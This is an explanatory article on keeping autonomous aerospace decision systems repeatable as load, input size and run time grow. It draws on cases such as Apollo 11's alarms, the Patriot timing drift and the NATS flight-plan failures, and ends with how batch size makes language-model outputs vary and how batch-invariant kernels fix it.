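# Repeatable decisions from autonomous systems as input volume grows, and explanations when their answers change

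## What repeatability means for an autonomous decision system

A system is repeatable if it gives the same answer when the same case comes up again under the same stated conditions, as a pocket calculator does. Autonomous decision systems, which choose or recommend actions aboard aircraft and spacecraft and in their control rooms, can lose this repeatability as they take on more input. When an answer changes, someone will usually want to know why, so engineers try to replay the decision by running it again from its saved inputs, settings and software version. A decision that nobody can replay is hard to explain, so keeping answers the same and explaining why they change are closely related problems.

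Aerospace engineers still disagree about what "autonomous" means. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, defines autonomous systems as air and space systems that achieve goals within delegated and bounded authority, independently or with limited human intervention. Decision aids fall just short of this definition because they recommend an action and leave a person or another machine to take it.

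An imaginary decision aid that recommends the landing order for aircraft approaching an airport can illustrate these concepts. Its inputs are each aircraft's position, speed, size and fuel state, together with the wind and the runway in use. An air traffic controller accepts or overrules its recommendation. On the scale in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, the aid would be Level 1B, assistance to a human in selecting decisions and actions. It has no authority to act, but the question of whether its answers repeat is the same as for a system with that authority.

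Deciding whether an answer has changed requires an expected answer to compare it with. This may be a requirement, a plan, an earlier answer to the same case or the output of a trusted second system. A deviation is an output that differs from the expected answer by more than a stated tolerance. For the adviser, the tolerance might allow no swaps among the next four aircraft to land and one swap further back.

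### Same answer, right answer

A system is deterministic if a stated set of inputs and settings fully fixes its output, so whether a system counts as deterministic depends on what the set includes. Suppose the adviser breaks ties between two aircraft in favour of the one whose radar report reached the computer first. The adviser is deterministic if the set includes the arrival time of every message, as the engineer's list of inputs does. A controller who presents the same traffic picture twice may still get two different orders, because the controller's list leaves out message timing.

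Official usage combines predictability, timing and repeatability in the term "determinism". Following an older avionics standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines determinism in *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) as the ability to produce a predictable outcome from preceding operations and data, within a specific period of time and "with repeatability". In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) set out to define the term but dropped it for the rest of their report as too complex, because every physical system has some randomness, if only from sensor noise. This randomness matters only if it causes appreciable variation in what the system does. For example, the exact processor cycle in which a calculation runs can vary a great deal from one time frame to the next without any noticeable effect outside the system,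 as long as the whole computation finishes before its deadline.

Stability, by contrast, concerns cases that are nearly the same. Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007), in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, describe a system that is deterministic but not stable. An unmanned aircraft turns right if an obstacle's relative heading is zero degrees or more, and left otherwise. It therefore turns right for an obstacle at +0.01 degrees and left for one at −0.01 degrees. An observer who can measure headings only to about one degree sees it turn opposite ways in what looks like the same situation. Neidhoefer and colleagues call such a system ideally deterministic but functionally nondeterministic, meaning that its behaviour does not repeat within the observer's limits of measurement. They also simulated five vehicles using a popular avoidance method, with four of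 them on routes that crossed at a central point. In four runs with a little noise in the starting positions, the starts looked identical but the outcomes were drastically different.

EASA puts stability into a formula. A model f is stable if

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

where x and x′ are two inputs, the bars measure distance, and δ (delta) and ε (epsilon) are positive numbers. In words, inputs closer than delta give outputs closer than epsilon. This works well for quantities that vary smoothly, such as a predicted landing time. It is awkward for a landing order. Measure the distance between two orders by the number of pairs of aircraft that trade places, and set epsilon at one, so that stability means no change in the order at all. If that held for every two traffic pictures closer than delta, one could go from any picture to any other in steps shorter than delta and never see the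 order change. The adviser would have to give one order for all traffic, forever.

So a useful adviser must have boundaries at which its answer flips, and what matters in practice is where they are. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives a local version of the property that suits outputs of this kind. It requires every input within delta of a particular input x₀ to yield the same output. Engineers can demand this for ordinary traffic and accept a flip where two aircraft are nearly tied. They can also stop the list from switching back and forth at the boundary by having the adviser keep its current order until another is better by, say, thirty seconds. But the previous order then becomes part of the case, because it helps determine the next one, and anyone who wants to repeat the decision must save it.

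EASA has a separate entry for the stability of the learning algorithm, which means that small changes to the training data do not change the resulting model much. An adviser could pass every stability test on Monday's traffic and still give different answers after its makers retrain it on a slightly different year of records.

Predictability depends on the person observing the system. EASA defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state in quantitative terms, and lists missing information and excessive complexity as limits on it. For example, ten aircraft can land in 3,628,800 different orders. Even if an advisory system searches these orders by a fixed rule, and so may be deterministic, the controller still cannot say beforehand which one it will recommend.

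A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Goodloe describes a system as correct if, whenever the initial conditions are true and the system executes, it ends in a state where the requirement is true. Suppose a bug in the adviser's code sorts fuel states in the wrong direction, so that the aircraft with the least fuel lands last. The adviser will make that mistake on every run. This makes the bug far easier to find than an intermittent one, but agreement among repeated runs is no evidence that the landing order is safe.

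### Three ways for the input to grow

"Input volume" covers three separate quantities, and each could change the adviser's answer by its own route.

Load is the number of cases a system handles at once. Suppose the adviser serves several airports from one computer and returns the best order it can find in half a second. On a quiet morning it examines most of the possibilities in that time, but on a busy evening it examines far fewer, so the same traffic picture can produce a different list. Programs running side by side on a processor with several cores also compete for memory and for the connections between cores. The FAA warns that this contention can slow safety-critical software until it runs out of time, and can change the order in which the processor carries out its transactions, which may make the software's behaviour nondeterministic.

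Input length is the size of a single case. With eight aircraft, the adviser might try all 40,320 landing orders. A ninth raises the count to 362,880, so the program switches to a shortcut to save time. The ninth aircraft is still an hour away, but the shortcut swaps the two that are about to land. The case has technically changed because the list has a new entry, but the information about those two aircraft is the same as before.

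Run length is the number of decisions the system has already made. If the adviser corrects its estimates of flying time a little after every landing, its evening answers reflect several hundred corrections made since the morning. Wilkinson and colleagues list this as a weakness of adaptive systems, which alter their own behaviour through feedback, because only someone who knows a system's learning history can predict its performance. Freezing the model before it enters service stops these corrections, and according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the first version of a coming standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models. A frozen adviser can still drift if the software around it keeps a running total or a log that feeds into later answers.

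At a real airport, all three would rise together over an evening, making it hard to tell afterwards which one changed the answer. Testers therefore need to raise them one at a time. Firesmith and Binder's (2016) slides, *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, recommend several kinds of test that roughly match these three: load tests that vary the demand over time, volume tests that use large amounts of data, and soak tests that run the system for a long period.

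### What a passed test is worth

Civil aviation has an established method for showing that software does what it should, and the method relies on repeatability. Its central document is DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 to succeed DO-178B of 1992. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the tracing the standard requires for the most critical software. Developers link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to source code and test cases. They also link every piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts as a defect even if it works.

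For the adviser, one system requirement might be that an aircraft with a declared fuel emergency lands before any aircraft without one. A software requirement then specifies how the program recognises the emergency and where it places the aircraft, and particular lines of code implement it. A test presents three aircraft, the most distant of which has an emergency, and passes if the program puts that one first. Anyone can trace the rule to its code and test, or trace a line of code back to the rule it serves.

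The test at the end of the chain is useful only if the behaviour repeats. Firesmith and Binder point out that many developers assume that they control the inputs, that the system is deterministic and that exactly one outcome is right, and conclude that the same test will always yield the same result. Suppose instead that the adviser misplaces the emergency aircraft in one run out of ten, depending on something that nobody recorded. The test then passes nine times in ten despite the fault. A programmer who sees it fail, changes a line and sees it pass has learned almost nothing about whether the change fixed the fault. Repeating the test many times can recover some of the lost confidence, but it gives an estimate of the failure rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

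Safety assurance in general also depends on repeatable behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues trace its requirements to the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system enters operation. AIAA defines assurance as confidence that a system will perform its function "safely and repeatedly".

### How training breaks the chain

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose the adviser's makers replace the hand-written rules with a neural network trained on ten years of landing orders that controllers chose. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its landing orders resemble the controllers'. The network may well have learned the fuel rule, in the sense that it usually puts emergencies first, but no line of code contains the rule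 and no single parameter corresponds to it. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". AIAA acknowledges in its white paper that tracing requirements into the model itself, in both directions, may be impossible.

The remaining evidence comes from tests. The makers hold back some of the recorded cases, run the network on them and count how often it agrees with the controllers. If it agrees in 97 cases out of 100, they have a statistical argument about similar traffic, but they can't tell from the design which cases it will disagree on. Zietsman quotes an earlier EASA study, which says that the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic".

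That phrase can wrongly suggest that a trained network may give different outputs for the same input, and Zietsman's own account comes close to this mistake by treating neural networks in general as unrepeatable in this sense. A network with fixed weights that does its arithmetic in a fixed order returns the same output for the same input every time. Some systems, including language models, deliberately add randomness when they produce an answer, but this is a setting, not a consequence of training. The statistical link is between the requirement and the behaviour, and it would exist even if the adviser always gave the same answer to the same case.

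A passed test is evidence about fewer other inputs for a neural network than for hand-written code. In hand-written code, a tester can see that all traffic pictures with a single declared emergency take the same branch, so one passed test is good evidence for the others. Testers can't group a neural network's inputs this way. Goodloe notes that the obvious substitute, choosing tests until every neuron has been active, is easy to achieve and means little. Stability therefore matters more for learned components than for conventional ones. If engineers can show that the output holds steady within some distance of a tested case, the test covers all the cases within that distance. EASA has responded with a set of objectives, called learning assurance, that shift much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process.

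### When an answer ought to change

A decision system can be too repeatable. When the wind turns and an airport switches runways, an adviser that recommended the same order of aircraft as before would be useless. Wilkinson and colleagues argue more broadly for adaptive systems, because a fixed design has to compromise across all the conditions its designers foresaw, while an adaptive one can adjust to the conditions it meets, including some that no one foresaw.

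Most of this is compatible with repeatability. If the wind has turned, the case is a new one, so the answer can differ. Adaptation is harder to reconcile with repeatability, because the reason for a new answer then comes from the system's history. An adaptive adviser can be repeatable only if its accumulated corrections count as part of the case and are saved with each decision.

A better objection is that a case can have several right answers. The FAA (2003) took this view of the software tools that developers use to build and check avionics. It said that requiring exactly the same output from the same apparent input was too restrictive, and it accepted a tool as deterministic if every possible variation in its output was correct. It still required identical output from any tool that affects the final program loaded into the aircraft. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) has since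 revised the 2003 order, but the reasoning is sound for a tool whose output an engineer will check without time pressure.

It carries over badly to the adviser. Two landing orders may be equally good on paper, but once pilots have begun to slow down or turn for one of them, switching to the other uses extra fuel and takes up their attention. Neidhoefer and colleagues give a clearer example, in which two aircraft meet head-on. Passing on the right and passing on the left are equally safe, provided both pilots pick the same side. If each picks at random, they stay on a collision course half the time. Aviation rules therefore require everyone to turn right, and this rule is useful almost entirely because it is the same every time.

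They also say that determinism is unwelcome in a war zone, where an adversary could exploit it. Even there, an aircraft's program can draw its random choices from a generator and record the generator's secret starting number, so that the enemy cannot predict a manoeuvre but the owner's engineers can replay it exactly.

The reasonable aim, then, is for the system to change its answer only for a reason found in the case itself, such as a fuel emergency or a closed runway. It should not change its answer because another airport asked for advice at the same moment, or because of how many aircraft have already landed that day.

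## How conventional aerospace software fails as inputs grow, and how it is built to avoid it

Aircraft, spacecraft and control centres ran on hand-written rules for decades before anyone proposed learned components for them. That rule-based software can also change its answers as its input grows. It can run short of time or memory, let a small error build up over days of running, or stop at an input that its tests did not include.

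### Too much work for the processor

The guidance computer of Apollo 11's lunar module raised five alarms during the descent to the Moon in July 1969. Two weeks later, the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which had written the landing software, explained them to NASA in a letter, *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969). The crew's checklist called for a rendezvous radar switch position in which two electronic units received signals that were out of step with each other. As a result, the units sent the computer up to 12,800 meaningless pulses a second. Each pulse took 11.72 microseconds to process, so at the maximum rate they used 15% of the computer's time. The computer normally ran at about 90% of capacity during the busiest part of the descent, according to NASA's mission report, so the pulses could raise the total demand to about 105%.

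A scheduling program called the Executive gave the processor to whichever waiting job had the highest priority. Every two seconds a clock requested a new run of Servicer, even if the last run hadn't finished. Servicer worked out the craft's position and steered it, and each run held its own block of working memory until it ended. As the pulses slowed the jobs, unfinished copies of Servicer piled up until the Executive had no free blocks left and raised an alarm. The laboratory reached this diagnosis partly by elimination. Only three of the jobs that could run during the landing needed the larger type of memory block, and the computer had five such blocks, so it could run out only if it held multiple copies of the same job.

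Priorities alone would not have saved the landing. Servicer fell behind because no job in the laboratory's table had a lower priority. The laboratory had considered letting the Executive drop the lowest-priority job in an overload, but rejected the idea because that job might still be crucial. Instead, each alarm set off a restart that cleared every job and then resumed only those the programmers had listed as essential, close to the point each had reached. This removed the stale copies of Servicer, as well as optional work, such as extra displays the astronauts had called up, until they asked for it again. NASA found no effect on guidance or control. Adler (1998), one of the programmers, recalled in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that mission control could let the landing continue because MIT had tested the restart so thoroughly, although he remembered a different job as the one that piled up.

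Replaying the descent from the checklist and switch settings might not have reproduced the same alarms. The phase between the two radar signals was random, so the number of stray pulses could differ each time. The first two alarms also came about ten seconds after the crew called up an extra display. The laboratory's simulator left out the pulses. Some people at the time knew about the radar connection, and many knew what a 15% loss would do to the landing program, but, in the letter's words, "these folks never got together on the subject".

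### Work that grows faster than traffic

In air traffic software, extra load can come from the traffic itself rather than from a stray signal, as it did on Apollo 11. A program that checks every pair among n aircraft for conflicts makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because each aircraft pairs with n − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ten aircraft need 45 comparisons and sixty need 1,770, so six times the traffic requires about 39 times as many comparisons.

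An invented example shows how this affects a schedule. One processor runs three tasks. A tracking update runs every 50 milliseconds and takes 10 milliseconds. A conflict check runs every 200 milliseconds and takes 0.1 milliseconds per pair of aircraft. A display update runs every 500 milliseconds and takes 50 milliseconds. Each task must finish before its next run is due. Under a common method called rate-monotonic scheduling, the task that runs most often has the highest priority and can interrupt the others.

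Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that independent tasks scheduled this way will always meet their deadlines if their combined share of the processor is no more than

n(2^(1/n) − 1)

where n is now the number of periodic tasks. The bound is 100% for one task, 83% for two and 78% for three, and it falls towards 69% as tasks are added.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Conflict check (ms) | Processor share | Result |
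|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 32% | Within the bound |
| 44 | 946 | 94.6 | 77% | Within the bound |
| 52 | 1,326 | 132.6 | 96% | Over the bound, but all deadlines met |
| 53 | 1,378 | 137.8 | 99% | Display update late |
| 60 | 1,770 | 177.0 | 119% | Conflict check late as well |

The bound is conservative, so a schedule that exceeds it may still work. Between 45 and 52 aircraft, engineers have to add up all the possible interruptions to check, and in this example the schedule meets every deadline. At 53 aircraft, the display starts to miss its deadlines, although the processor still has about 1% of its time free. A test with 50 aircraft would have passed, but at 60 the controller may get conflict warnings based on old positions.

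A better program would compare only aircraft that are near each other, which cuts the number of comparisons on most days. This helps much less in the worst case, when bad weather closes a runway and the aircraft are all circling the same airport.

### An error that grows with running time

A Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

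The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary. It becomes 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern repeating forever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's table of errors matches a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860/2²³, or about 0.0999999046. The arithmetic is then:

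- Error per tick: 0.1 − 838,860/2²³ = 0.8/2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters because a Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. The radar looked for the missile only inside a calculated patch of sky called the range gate. GAO's table shows the gate shifting by 7 metres after one hour of running, 55 after eight, 137 after twenty and 687 after a hundred. Army officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached half the gate, which happened after about 20 hours.

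The conversion error is only about one part in a million, and subtraction would cancel nearly all of the accumulated error if it affected both of the times that the software compared. Shifts this large can arise only if the software compares a time that carries the accumulated error with one that does not.

The system would therefore have responded differently to the same missile on the same path depending on how long it had been running. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing the drift, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

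The Israelis found the drift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriot batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Without recorded data, the drift would have been very hard to spot from individual engagements.

### One flight plan that fills the memory

On 30 April 2014, a single flight plan caused the main computer system to fail at Los Angeles Center, which handles air traffic over much of the south-western United States. The system, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), had received a plan for a U-2 spy plane, which flies far above airliners. According to an FAA statement quoted in the National Academies' 2015 review of the agency's modernisation programme, the software treated the U-2 as a flight below 10,000 feet and began working out how to keep it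 clear of all the traffic at those altitudes. This used a large amount of memory and interrupted the computer's other flight-processing work.

In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2014), people familiar with the incident said that ERAM limited the amount of data for each aircraft and that most flights came nowhere near the limit. The U-2's flight plan came close because its route went in and out of the center's airspace several times. The plan also lacked an altitude. A controller entered the usual 60,000 feet, which added to the data, and the software began to consider every altitude from the ground to infinity. It then restarted repeatedly. Accounts of the length of the outage differ. Hampton (2014), a Department of Transportation official, told the Senate in *Progress and Challenges in Meeting Expectations for NextGen* that the system was overloaded for about two hours, while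 the head of the local controllers' union put the complete shutdown at 46 minutes.

Restarting worked for Apollo 11 because it dropped enough work to relieve the overload for a while. At Los Angeles, the flight plan that caused the trouble was still there after each restart, and the backup had the same bad data and failed too.

The FAA then required altitudes in flight plans and gave the system more memory. But the National Academies committee argued that without proof that no possible set of flight plans can exceed the new limit, another unlikely combination could still bring the system down. It wanted the software to monitor its own resources and to ask users to confirm implausible entries, as banking websites do with unusually large payments.

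ERAM had memory problems again in August 2015, this time because of how long it had been running. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *FAA* that a new function let controllers customise their displays, and their changes stayed in memory until they filled the available storage. Each change was harmless on its own, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.

### An input that nobody had tested

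The UK's flight-planning system stopped on 28 August 2023 while processing a plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Independent reported that the route contained the code DVL twice, once for Devils Lake in North Dakota and once for Deauville in northern France. The system has to work out where each flight enters and leaves UK airspace. According to BTW Media, the ambiguous code contributed to the system choosing an exit point that came before the entry point. The software could not continue after this contradiction, so it raised a critical exception and stopped.

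The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018, or about three million a year, according to The Stack's account of the final report from NATS, which runs the system. At that rate, a combination that occurs in only one plan in 15 million will turn up about once every five years. The plan would have stopped the system even in light traffic, and heavier traffic only makes such a plan turn up sooner.

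The backup had a separate location, power supply and data feeds, but it ran the same software. It received the same plan and stopped within about 20 seconds, because the software always responded to that case in the same way. Switching to an identical backup, or voting between several identical computers, protects against a broken part but not against a mistake in the program they share.

There can be good reasons for software to stop when it meets a contradiction. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report on an earlier NATS failure, explains that the designers made the server shut down after an internal mismatch because it could put wrong data in front of controllers. Shutting down makes sense if nobody can tell how far the error has spread. It is much harder to justify when the program could set aside one bad flight plan for a person to examine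 and go on to the next.

Once the system was down, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800, so NATS severely cut traffic to keep the airspace safe. About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled and another 400,000 suffered delays. According to Airport Technology, NATS has since added filters that keep out plans with the same fault and has written instructions for a quicker recovery. It also asked the manufacturer for a permanent change to the software.

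### Design rules and what they cost

Engineers who write safety-critical software accept restrictions that let them calculate, before it enters service, the most time and memory it can ever need.

The timing calculation starts with the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on a particular processor for any permitted input. Engineers estimate it either by measuring many runs and adding a margin, or by analysing every path through the code with a model of the hardware. Every loop needs a known maximum number of iterations, so the conflict check must have a limit on the number of aircraft. With a limit of 44 aircraft, the example schedule always fits within its bound.

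Reserving capacity for the worst case leaves the processor idle most of the time. On a day with ten aircraft, the example uses 32% of its capacity but has to reserve 77%. The gap is wider on modern processors, which load data they predict a program will need next and run much slower when the prediction is wrong. Apollo's programmers also required a margin: the landing software had to tolerate an unexplained loss of about 10% of the computer's time. They met this requirement by adjusting the code and the length of the guidance cycle, but the stray pulses took 15%.

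Worst-case times can also make answers more repeatable. The landing-order adviser's makers could have it stop after checking a fixed number of orders, rather than when its half-second runs out. They could use the worst-case time to choose a number that it can always check within the half-second. The same traffic would then produce the same list at any hour. On quiet mornings, though, the adviser would stop while it still had time to find a better order.

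Goodloe notes that guidelines for safety-critical software also forbid recursion and dynamic memory allocation so that engineers can bound the resources the software uses. A recursive procedure calls itself, and each call takes more memory, so a complicated enough input can use up all the memory available. With dynamic allocation, a program requests memory as it runs. Whether it gets any depends on what it has done before, so the same request can succeed at one time and fail at another. Without these techniques, programmers must set aside memory for the largest permitted case and rewrite some naturally recursive algorithms as loops.

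A fixed memory area is not enough, as the U-2 case showed. Engineers also need to prove how much memory the largest permitted input will use, and decide what the software should do with anything larger.

Partitioning stops programs on the same computer from disturbing one another. Space partitioning uses hardware to block each program from writing to another's memory. Time partitioning gives each program fixed slots in a repeating schedule, for example 20 milliseconds out of every 100, and the program has to stop when its slot ends. If the landing-order adviser had a partition for each airport, a rush at one could no longer shorten the search at another. But a quiet airport's unused time would be wasted, and a request that just missed its slot would wait another 80 milliseconds. The processor also loses a little time whenever it switches between partitions.

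Partition boundaries have to be in the right places. Separating flight-plan processing from the radar display would have protected the display at Los Angeles, but every other flight plan would still have shared a partition with the U-2's.

Contention between processor cores makes this separation harder. In the example schedule, if traffic from other cores lengthens the tracking update from 10 milliseconds to 15, the total load with 44 aircraft rises from 77% to 87%. That is above the bound, so the guarantee no longer applies.

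EASA's guidance on multi-core processors, AMC 20-193, and the matching FAA circular cover this interference. Applicants are expected to identify every route by which one core can delay another and show that they have dealt with each one. They also have to show that the programs' combined demand stays within what the shared parts can supply, and that each program still finishes on time when all of them run together. Engineers can switch off some cores, give each core its own share of the cache, or limit how often a core can access main memory. All of these measures reduce the speed that made the processor attractive. Without strong partitioning, a change to one program can also mean retesting the others on the processor.

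Even with all these rules, a system needs a stated capacity and a plan for when the load exceeds it. In the example, the software could warn the controller when the 45th aircraft arrives and check distant pairs less often, while still checking close ones every time. Answers about the distant pairs would then depend on load, but in a way the designers chose and can record. The drawback is that some users get poorer service, and programmers have to decide in advance what is dispensable. The MIT letter called Apollo's list of essential jobs a "two-edged sword", because a programmer might leave out a crucial one.

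Two of the Apollo programmers proposed starting each guidance cycle when the previous one finished instead of every two seconds. Under heavy load, cycles would have taken longer, and no backlog would have built up. The laboratory saw great advantages in this, but varying cycle lengths would have made it harder to verify that the steering stayed stable.

The limit can also be wrong. The NATS system that failed in December 2014 could handle 193 controller and supervisor roles, but one check in its software, written in the 1990s, used a limit of 151. On 11 December NATS added some military roles, which brought the total to 153 for the first time. The next day a controller accidentally put a workstation into a rarely used viewing mode that triggered the check. The main server shut down, the backup processed the same command and also shut down, and about 150 flights were cancelled.

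Walmsley and colleagues say detailed system logs helped engineers find the fault within hours in a program of over two million lines. But NATS lifted its last traffic restriction at 20:30, fifteen minutes before the meeting at which its engineers reported that 153 roles were still active. Another press of the wrong button could have shut the system down again, so managers ordered seven roles removed immediately.

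## Why a language model's answer can depend on server load, and how to prevent it

The Apollo and Los Angeles computers changed their behaviour when they ran short of processor time or memory. A language model, the kind of learned component behind chatbots, can change its answer when its server gets only slightly busier, even if the server has plenty of capacity left. This happens because of how computers round numbers when they add them.

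Suppose the makers of the landing-order adviser rebuild it around a language model that reads a text description of the traffic and writes a landing order. Several airports send requests to the same server. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses the scores to pick one. The model then reads the text with that token added and repeats the process.

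### From a rounding error to a different word

Each score comes from very long sums, and the computer rounds after every addition, so the way the additions are grouped can change the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact sum is 101.2. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, and the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second comes to 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

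Three digits is close to the precision of real language models, which usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps between two and three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

The order of addition depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. Servers run language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server gathers the requests in progress into a batch and passes them through the model together. Small programs called kernels divide the arithmetic among the cores in a way that depends on the batch size.

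*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and rows of four numbers. If the batch holds a single row, the kernel gives half of it to each core to keep both busy, then adds the two partial sums. If the batch holds four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and each core adds the numbers in each row from left to right. With the numbers from the example, the same row would total 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

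Batch size follows load closely because servers add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so a batch can grow or shrink in the middle of an answer. Other airports' requests can affect the adviser's answer only by changing how the kernel divides the work, since their data isn't used in the adviser's calculations.

A difference in the last digit usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because the most likely token is far ahead of the rest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million points in the output of three models. At about 1% of those points, the top token was at most about 1.1 times as likely as the second. A 1,000-token answer would contain about ten such points. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the top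 two tokens switched places. Under one combination of hardware and batch size, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

If each token has a chance p of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Suppose p, the chance that any given token changes, is one in a thousand. An adviser that wrote only a 20-token landing order would change it about 2% of the time. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the reasoning would change somewhere about 63% of the time, though the landing order might stay the same.

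A single changed token can alter everything after it, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further stretch in common. The answers had clearly diverged, although comparing texts position by position exaggerates the change in meaning, since one extra word shifts every word after it.

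### Why setting the temperature to zero does not help

A server normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it adds. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score. This removes the random choice, but the answers can still vary because rounding alters the scores before the server picks a token, and may change which token scores highest. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either, for the same reason.

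*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that the kernels language models use to produce answers almost never add numbers in order of arrival. It therefore rejects the explanation many engineers gave, which is that each GPU core adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem in roughly those terms. The company's engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But multiplying one row on its own gave a different result from multiplying it as one of 2,048 rows.

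So the server is deterministic if we count every request in the batch as part of its input. It returns the same answers when it receives the same requests, grouped in the same way. Each user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, just as the controller in the earlier example couldn't see the timing of radar messages.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of zero. The server produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". When the engineers switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

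Both birthplaces are correct, so that first difference was harmless. On problems with one right answer, such differences can change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9 percentage points. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point.

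The 9-point standard deviation looks large partly because the test is small. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is about three problems. The 12 combinations also differed in hardware, which does not change with server load. Cooper and colleagues measured the effects of batching and hardware separately. When they reran the same problems on the same GPU and changed only how the problems were grouped into batches, up to 25% of the outputs differed, depending on the language model and the test. Between different types of GPU, the text differed for 31% to 100% of the problems.

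Average scores can also hide these changes, because accuracy stays the same if as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. That may not matter to a researcher comparing models, but it matters to a controller, which gets only one answer for each decision.

### Fixing the order of addition

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, in a batch of one. Gond and colleagues reject this for commercial servers because it wastes most of the GPU's capacity. That waste might well be acceptable for an adviser that has its own computer and receives a request every few seconds. Its makers would still have to control how the server splits long inputs and reuses stored results, because both can also change the order in which numbers are added.

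Another option is to calculate with more digits. In the usual 32-bit format, rounding differences are thousands of times smaller, so they overturn far fewer choices. Yuan and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the variation in test scores but doubled memory use and running time. They reduced the memory use with a method called LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and expands them to 32 as needed. Cooper and colleagues showed that extra precision can't eliminate these changes entirely, because near-ties come in every size. Making the rounding error ten times smaller only makes overturned choices ten times rarer.

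Thinking Machines Lab made the kernels batch-invariant, meaning that each request gets exactly the same numerical result regardless of the size of its batch or the other requests in it. This required a separate fix for each of the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up long rows of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires summing their squares. A kernel can assign each token's row of numbers to a single core, and this works unchanged for any large batch. When a batch is too small to occupy every core, an ordinary kernel would split the rows to use the spare cores, but the batch-invariant version leaves them idle.

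Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Standard software has many versions of the matrix multiplication kernel and chooses the fastest for the batch size. Some versions split each sum between cores, and some use different circuits on the chip that add in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration in every case. Thinking Machines Lab reported a speed loss of about 20%. Gond and colleagues found that the same kernel's peak speed on their own GPU was 63% lower than that of the standard kernel, which used newer features of the chip.

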